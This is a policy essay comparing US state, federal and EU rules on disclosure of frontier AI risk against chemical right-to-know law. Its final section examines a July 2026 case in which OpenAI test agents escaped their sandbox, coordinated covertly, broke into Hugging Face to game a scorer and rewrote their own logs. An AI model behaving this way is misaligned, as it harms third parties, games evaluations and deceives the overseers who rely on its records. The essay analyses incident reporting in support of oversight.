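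California's public-records law does not cover incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports. The act's stated reason is that they may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Secrecy makes sense in the first weeks, while attackers could still exploit the flaw an incident revealed, but the exemption has no time limit and will still apply long after the developer has repaired the flaw. The 1986 act, by contrast, lets anyone read the written notice that a company files after a chemical release.

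Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Few companies train frontier models, so even a short description of one incident might identify the developer, which gives the office a reason to write very little. Anonymous totals cannot put pressure on individual companies the way the Toxics Release Inventory did.

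The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate when they take concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising such concerns. These protections do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. Rajkumar Keswani's reporting on Bhopal relied on two men the factory had fired, and this chapter would give an AI reporter's sources no more protection than those men had.

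Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Citizens cannot sue over a missing document, although they can under the 1986 act.

### What New York and Illinois add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was rewritten to follow California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

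New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which stops the developer from gaining time by postponing the conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to notify the state.

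Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, while SB 53 doesn't require a public list of the companies it covers. Such a list is a very basic disclosure, but the public can hardly begin to ask about AI risk without knowing which developers exist, just as a town needed to know which chemical plants existed.

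Repeat violations of New York's act can cost up to $3 million each. The state's yearly summaries start in 2028, a year after California's, and as in California, the incident reports are closed to the public. The act has no whistleblower chapter like California's. But the new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York could expand public disclosure without passing another law.

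Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Most other provisions take effect a year earlier, though according to Wilson Sonsini (2026) the framework requirement also starts in 2028. According to the sponsor's account, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, companies would also publish redacted audit reports and report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

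A similar duty might have shown people living near the Bhopal plant at least part of Union Carbide's confidential 1982 audit. The Illinois audit may reveal less. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a safety audit of frontier models, but Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of the company's compliance. A compliance audit improves on self-reporting and can establish that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but the auditor may never ask whether those tests were good enough.

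### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has not imposed a general disclosure duty on frontier developers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. At the same event, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said he would reintroduce a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

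Much of the federal effort has gone into overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year ban on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

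Their revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and would go further than the state laws. Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Stolen weights and loss of control would count whether or not anyone was injured, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which would bring AI much closer to the chemical rule on trade secrets. Large developers would register, disclose their owners and publish a redacted annual audit, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of these developers.

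The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power to act on what they learn, which Jasanoff thought essential. The public would gain less, because incident reports would remain confidential and Congress would receive an anonymised summary each year from 2028.

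As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", because Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of statute it targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) defends a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

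Trahan changed course after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

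A floor would also be difficult to apply, because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker than 72 hours, but the July bill has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter. SB 53 already addresses part of this problem by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California. New York's act has a similar provision but requires that the state receive a copy of the report.

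A rival bill, H.R. 9917, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in January.

### Whether a light rule is enough

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the strongest case for California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in policies that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by requiring companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Governments can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

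Chemical regulators faced less of this dilemma because toxicologists already understood chlorine when EPA drew up its tables of distances. No comparable table exists for a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, so a detailed federal method written in 2025 might already be out of date. That is a good reason not to prescribe the tests too closely, but a weaker reason to keep the results secret, because evidence that only a few officials can read does not help outside researchers design better tests.

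California also has limited means of checking what developers disclose. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries, but no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand an unredacted document. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the act a first step and accept that California must strengthen its system of evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office itself. That is a reason to read their case with care, but they state its main weaknesses openly.

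Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that federal law should include audits and safety frameworks but objects to it preventing states from going further. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The omission matters more under a light rule than a strict one, because if officials cannot inspect a company and the company writes its own reports, an employee may be the only person able to tell them that a report is wrong.

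The chemical record also partly supports the group's objection to a ceiling, since the 1986 act left the states' earlier right-to-know laws in place. Industry's answer is that conflicting rules cost money, especially for small businesses, as Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at the December event. That concern is serious for AI law in general but weaker here, because the three frontier laws share their main definitions and affect few companies, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states.

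Companies could also object that these laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making pregnancy centres post notices. In 2024, a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

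A Tier II form fits comfortably within the *Zauderer* rule, since the weight of chlorine in a tank is a fact, and so is a model's release date. A developer that thinks AI catastrophe is fanciful could object more plausibly to publishing a framework for managing it, because the law would make the company discuss a disputed subject in the state's terms. California's defenders could reply that the company sets its own thresholds, may conclude that the risk is low, and is describing the safety of its own product, not its political opinions. The point about thresholds weakens as a state prescribes more detail, so the constitutional objection favours the light approach.

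The objection is much weaker against incident reports. The date when someone stole a model's weights, or when a model falsified its log, is as factual as the amount of gas that escaped from a reactor. Requiring developers to publish such facts would probably carry less constitutional risk than requiring them to publish summaries of risk assessments, which all three states already do. Yet all three keep the incidents confidential.

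## The EU AI Act: what developers tell the regulator and what the public sees

The European Union's AI Act gives officials far more information about frontier models than California's law does, but guarantees the public less information about the models' dangers. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as a regulation, so it applies directly in every member country, unlike the Seveso directives.

The act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, concludes that the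 EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws cover mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the EU act also covers large-scale manipulation, disrupted infrastructure, environmental harm and violations of rights.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. Developers must also record serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their equipment against attack.

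These duties are too general for a developer to know what to write, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Others, including Meta, which refused to sign that month, must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Each signatory writes a safety framework explaining how it identifies systemic risks, when it considers a risk unacceptable, and what precautions it will take before a model reaches that point. It sends the full text to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it.

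For each model, the company also writes a model report that describes the model, gives the results of the risk tests, and explains why the company judged the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any reports by outside evaluators and random samples of the test questions with the model's answers, so officials can see some of the evidence behind the company's scores. The report is due by the day of release, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. No official has to approve it, so the developer, unlike the owner of a large European chemical site, can go ahead the day it submits the report.

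The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

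The code treats a cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident even if it injures nobody, and gives the theft of a model's weights as an example. California requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But the code allows ten days to report a death. A developer may need several of those days to work out whether its model contributed, but ten days is a long time to wait for a warning.

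A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes test results and precautions in general terms, and may omit anything whose publication would weaken the precautions or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

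The developer is the first to decide whether publication is necessary, and the only test is whether it would help control the risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that outsiders have nothing to add and publish nothing, even if the people exposed to a model need the facts to accept or oppose it.

### One model and three groups of readers

Suppose a company that has signed the code releases a model above the threshold in Europe, where other firms build it into legal and customer-service software. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, also requires the company to keep technical documentation for officials, explain the model's capabilities and limits to the firms that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*,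 a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| Document | AI Office | Firms that build on the model | Anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model has crossed the threshold | Within two weeks | No | The model's name, on the Commission's list |
| Technical documentation, including training methods and test results | On request | No | No |
| Guide to the model's capabilities and limits | On request | Yes, without trade secrets | Only if the company publishes it |
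| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | In full | Summary, if the condition applies | Summary, if the condition applies |
| Model report | In full | Summary, if the condition applies | Summary, if the condition applies |
| Serious-incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | No | No |

The only substantial document that everyone is sure to get is a summary of the training content. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, explains that the summary lists the main data collections and helps copyright holders exercise their rights. It may help a novelist judge whether the company is likely to have used her books, but it won't tell a hospital director whether the model could help someone break into her network. Firms that build on the model get more information than she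 does, but their guide is meant to help them make a working product and does not have to include the company's tests of weapons knowledge.

Europeans can read more than the table suggests, partly because California's SB 53 requires transparency reports that anyone can read. That makes it hard to tell how much the code's conditional summaries add, since a company may already have published similar material for other reasons.

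A model that the company never releases may not appear in the table. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the company needs the model to provide a service to others. A model that the company uses only for research might not count as placed on the market. In California, though, a large developer would have to send officials regular summaries of any risk assessment of that use.

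### Whether a citizen can ask for the report

The Seveso directive by default lets the public request information that the authorities hold, whereas the AI Act makes such information confidential by default. Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, particularly trade secrets, source code and confidential business information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security to the interests they must protect. Article 55 applies these rules to every document that officials obtain under it. Officials may still issue warnings, but citizens cannot require them to do so.

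The AI Act does not let citizens request a model report. They would have to use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, which gives citizens and residents a right to request documents the Commission holds, including those that companies sent it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. The same applies to commercial interests and investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only some passages are sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. Applicants can ask it to reconsider a refusal, and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman.

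Her chances are uncertain. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents, such as merger files, are confidential, and it might claim the same for model reports. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the drug company's objections. A model report is similar because it also contains a company's tests of its own product and goes to a regulator. The resemblance is weaker on security, because clinical study reports rarely contain anything that would help an attacker.

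When a member of the public asks about emissions into the environment from a chemical site covered by the Seveso Directive, commercial secrecy cannot block the request. The AI Act has no similar exception to trade secrecy for any fact about a model, including harm the model has already done.

Complaints are nearly as restricted. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes one route for complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive control, one for whistleblowers, and one for firms that build on someone else's model. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to keep everything it receives through these routes confidential. An ordinary user can complain about a chatbot that the AI Office supervises, but only firms that build on a model can use the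 route for complaints about the model developer's own duties.

The EU protects employees who report wrongdoing more strongly than California does, though its whistleblower directive is less useful to staff in San Francisco. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and it sometimes protects workers who go to the press, for example if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

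### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office spent that year supporting companies, receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues". Models released before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

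Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw its model from the European market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

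The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives 24 August. By Mondaq's account, one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Some may have had only older models with more time to comply. Even so, the training summary is the one detailed document the act entitles everyone to read, and many companies had not published it a year after the duty began.

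Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under separate rules for finished AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, the act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so the developers had good reason to treat these as compulsory.

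The Commission has not named the recipients. The public learned from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. If so, voluntary disclosure did not satisfy even a regulator that could read the documents in confidence.

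These cases may also settle whether the act covers testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepts that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but says they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The text gives both sides some support, since one article exempts testing before release, but Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development.

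### Whether the public can rely on the regulator

Regulators who promise secrecy can ask for more information. A developer can send the AI Office the questions it used to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, which would be reckless to publish, and officials can compare those tests with another company's. A company may also be franker with officials than with the public. Union Carbide gave a congressional subcommittee a graver account of the dangers of aldicarb oxime than it later gave the hospitals at Institute. This example also shows that information held by officials may not reach the people who need it.

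The secrecy matters less if the regulator can use what it receives, but it is doubtful that the AI Office has the capacity to do so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety, and a later report gives the office about 125 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States restricted its export, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A model report is still useful when officials can't test the model, but they had to take the company's word for part of it.

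In the same AFP article, an anonymous EU official admits that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Officials in Bhopal had a similar reason to hesitate, since the pesticide plant employed so many people. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that Europeans could "feel safe at home", but declined to detail what the companies had supplied. He may well be right, since the Commission has much better evidence than the state government had when it assured its assembly that the Bhopal plant was safe. But outsiders cannot check his claim, and Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish even a count of the incidents reported to it.

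A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission, and it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, each member signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. The members could explain frontier AI to the public as a fire chief explains a chemical plant to a town, but they may not disclose what they read in confidence.

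Members of the European Parliament are in much the same position as the public. They can question the Commission, but the AI Act gives them no right to read a model report. The American chemical right-to-know act lets congressional committees see even the trade secrets that companies can withhold from residents. Without a similar right, if the Parliament voted on whether Europe should accept the danger, it would have to rely on the Commission's account of it.

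## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. The breach was an early test of California's rule on critical safety incidents, and state officials concluded that the rule did not require OpenAI to report it.

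### The sequence of events

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, and it ran them in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives dates for these events, mostly from OpenAI's own report.

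| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that leads up to the breach begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach has affected its own data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
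| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' private message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and outside investigators publish 91 pages |

OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. No reporting law could have made OpenAI give notice before 20 July, because it had not yet noticed the accident. Chemical operators are better placed to notice accidents. Staff at the Institute plant misjudged where the cloud would go, but they knew within minutes that something had escaped.

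OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and told the public about it. OpenAI also said that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test, a claim the outside investigators later corrected.

### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and METR took no payment. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

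They also found that the agents could already produce correct answers without solving the problems, but had no way to make the automated scorer accept those answers as honestly earned. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they spent considerable effort altering the logs of their own actions. Someone who had read only OpenAI's July announcement would have thought the agents were stealing an answer key.

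The outside investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's inquiry and its planned repairs. They could therefore explain what the agents did that week, but OpenAI alone judged whether it should have anticipated the breach.

OpenAI was fairly candid in its answer, writing that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs, in which models had exploited security flaws and broken out of their test environments. OpenAI knew about these near misses before the breach, much as Union Carbide knew the lesson of Bhopal before the leak at Institute, but nobody outside the company could ask what it was doing about them.

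OpenAI's report also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Without them, readers cannot tell how far the test pushed the agents towards the attack, so it is hard to judge how likely a repeat would be.

### California's definition, element by element

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies California's definition of a critical safety incident to the breach. Arnold and Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote it in July, before the long reports appeared. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the known losses were small, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm.

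That leaves the fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer. It has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

This element requires that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, but one could also say that they just used every means available. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The August findings make the element much easier to meet, because they show agents rewriting their own logs, which is a way of hiding what they did. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and not the company, but that distinction is weak because the company built the test to find out what its models do.

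The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it was meant to measure hacking skill on set problems in a closed environment. It was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the clause more broadly and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the words better, because the exclusion depends on the behaviour the test was meant to produce. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by saying it was testing the model at the time.

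Finally, the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since a break-in with limited losses falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. However, one of the routes to catastrophe in the act is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and several hundred agents had just carried out a cyberattack that their developer did not know about. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Whether it "materially" raises the risk of a disaster is a matter of opinion, and the developer is the first to judge it.

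Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported on 9 September that California officials said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The August reports were two weeks old by then. The state may have read the law correctly, in which case the fault lies with the law's definition, which New York and Illinois have copied.

Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the reporting test as much as to its high threshold. Finding out whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an event points to a larger danger, usually takes an investigation. The law requires a report only after an investigation has produced these findings, though the report ought to be what starts the investigation. Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have received only a brief summary, with far less information than OpenAI published voluntarily.

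### A threshold in pounds

The 1986 chemical rule does not have this problem. To decide whether to call the authorities, an operator needs only to estimate how much gas escaped and where it went. The operator does not need to know why the valve failed or whether a larger leak is now more likely.

Even without a unit like the pound, an AI rule could use a boundary like the fence. OpenAI's agents entered someone else's computers without permission. A rule based only on unauthorized entry would clearly have applied on 20 July, without anyone having to decide what counts as deception.

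However, a rule that required reporting only when an agent left the developer's network would have missed some of the earlier signs. Like the chemical act's exemption for on-site releases, it would exempt an agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the network, and those escapes provided the most useful warnings. AI reporting rules have good reason to go further than the 1986 act, because an agent that has left one enclosure may be a step away from the internet, whereas a small gas release inside a building usually disperses.

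### The Australian health portal

The Hugging Face breach became public within days because the victim noticed it. Disclosure can take longer when the first account does not come from a victim, as in the case of an Australian government portal for health statistics. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that, according to California, OpenAI's models obtained data that was not public.

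On 28 July, at least four weeks later, OpenAI published an update on its wider review. It reported that its models had accessed a few accounts during other evaluations, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The update did not mention a government system. OpenAI may not yet have known about the portal, which would be a failure of monitoring rather than candour. Either way, the update did not inform the Australians whose health system supplied the statistics.

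California's reporting deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face breach. It runs from discovery, so a company that is slow to look for incidents also reports them late. An agent that copies some records and leaves may never be noticed by the system's operators, so a reporting deadline does little without a duty to monitor. The rule probably would not have applied anyway, because access to a database injures nobody.

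### OpenAI's request and the state's lawsuit

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI made much the same argument against state regulation in 2025. The concern is fair, but SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and California could do the same with monitoring.

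Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. By September, in Pho's article, he called it a mistake to have chosen SB 53 over his broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California meanwhile turned to other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company for public nuisance and for breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges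 it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

Much of the suit is about what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has not given details of dozens of these incidents. The state describes the response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

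In the *Steel Co.* case, a warning letter was enough to make the company file its overdue forms, because the 1986 act listed exactly which ones it owed. Bonta has a subpoena and the powers of a large state, but SB 53 does not list incident records that OpenAI should have filed, so he has to argue about what he may see. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the court's discovery process might produce a fuller account of what happened. But the parties may settle first, lawsuits are slow, and the public depends on a judge to unseal what the state receives.

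### Reporting near misses

The most detailed proposals for changing the rules come from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, published on 18 September. Kara first recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. He also recommends that it cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, the settings in which the July agents were operating.

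Kara also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood's work shows the value of such investigations, but also the weakness of letting the company set the scope, since OpenAI chose which week they would study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much wider access, so that it can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

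He also recommends that developers make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and that the rules specify which data developers must keep. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only five days later, from OpenAI. According to Myrow, fifteen states have had to demand that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach because no frontier AI law had clearly required it to. The remaining recommendations are a trial of "safe harbor" protection for companies that report early and candidly, and a duty to plan repairs, with checks that the repairs happen and the lessons reach other developers.

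The European rules come closer to Kara's first aim, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the breach. But he notes that the rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to share what they learn. Even if California had a wider reporting duty, the reports would still be confidential, so Hugging Face's users would have learned nothing from them.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

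OpenAI's defenders can point to a good record in July and August. The company publicly took responsibility one day after it found the evidence. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline, had the law been in force, on 23 July. OpenAI then published far more than either state requires and let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger laws, agree that public discussion among researchers, some of them at rival companies, did a great deal to explain the event.

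But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and many people were trying to find out who was behind it, so silence would have been risky. Cases that nobody was investigating are better evidence of what companies do when they can choose freely. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. When KQED looked in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any escapes. Other developers may have had none, but outsiders can't tell. In September, OpenAI promised in a new framework to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", but the framework binds only OpenAI, which can change it.

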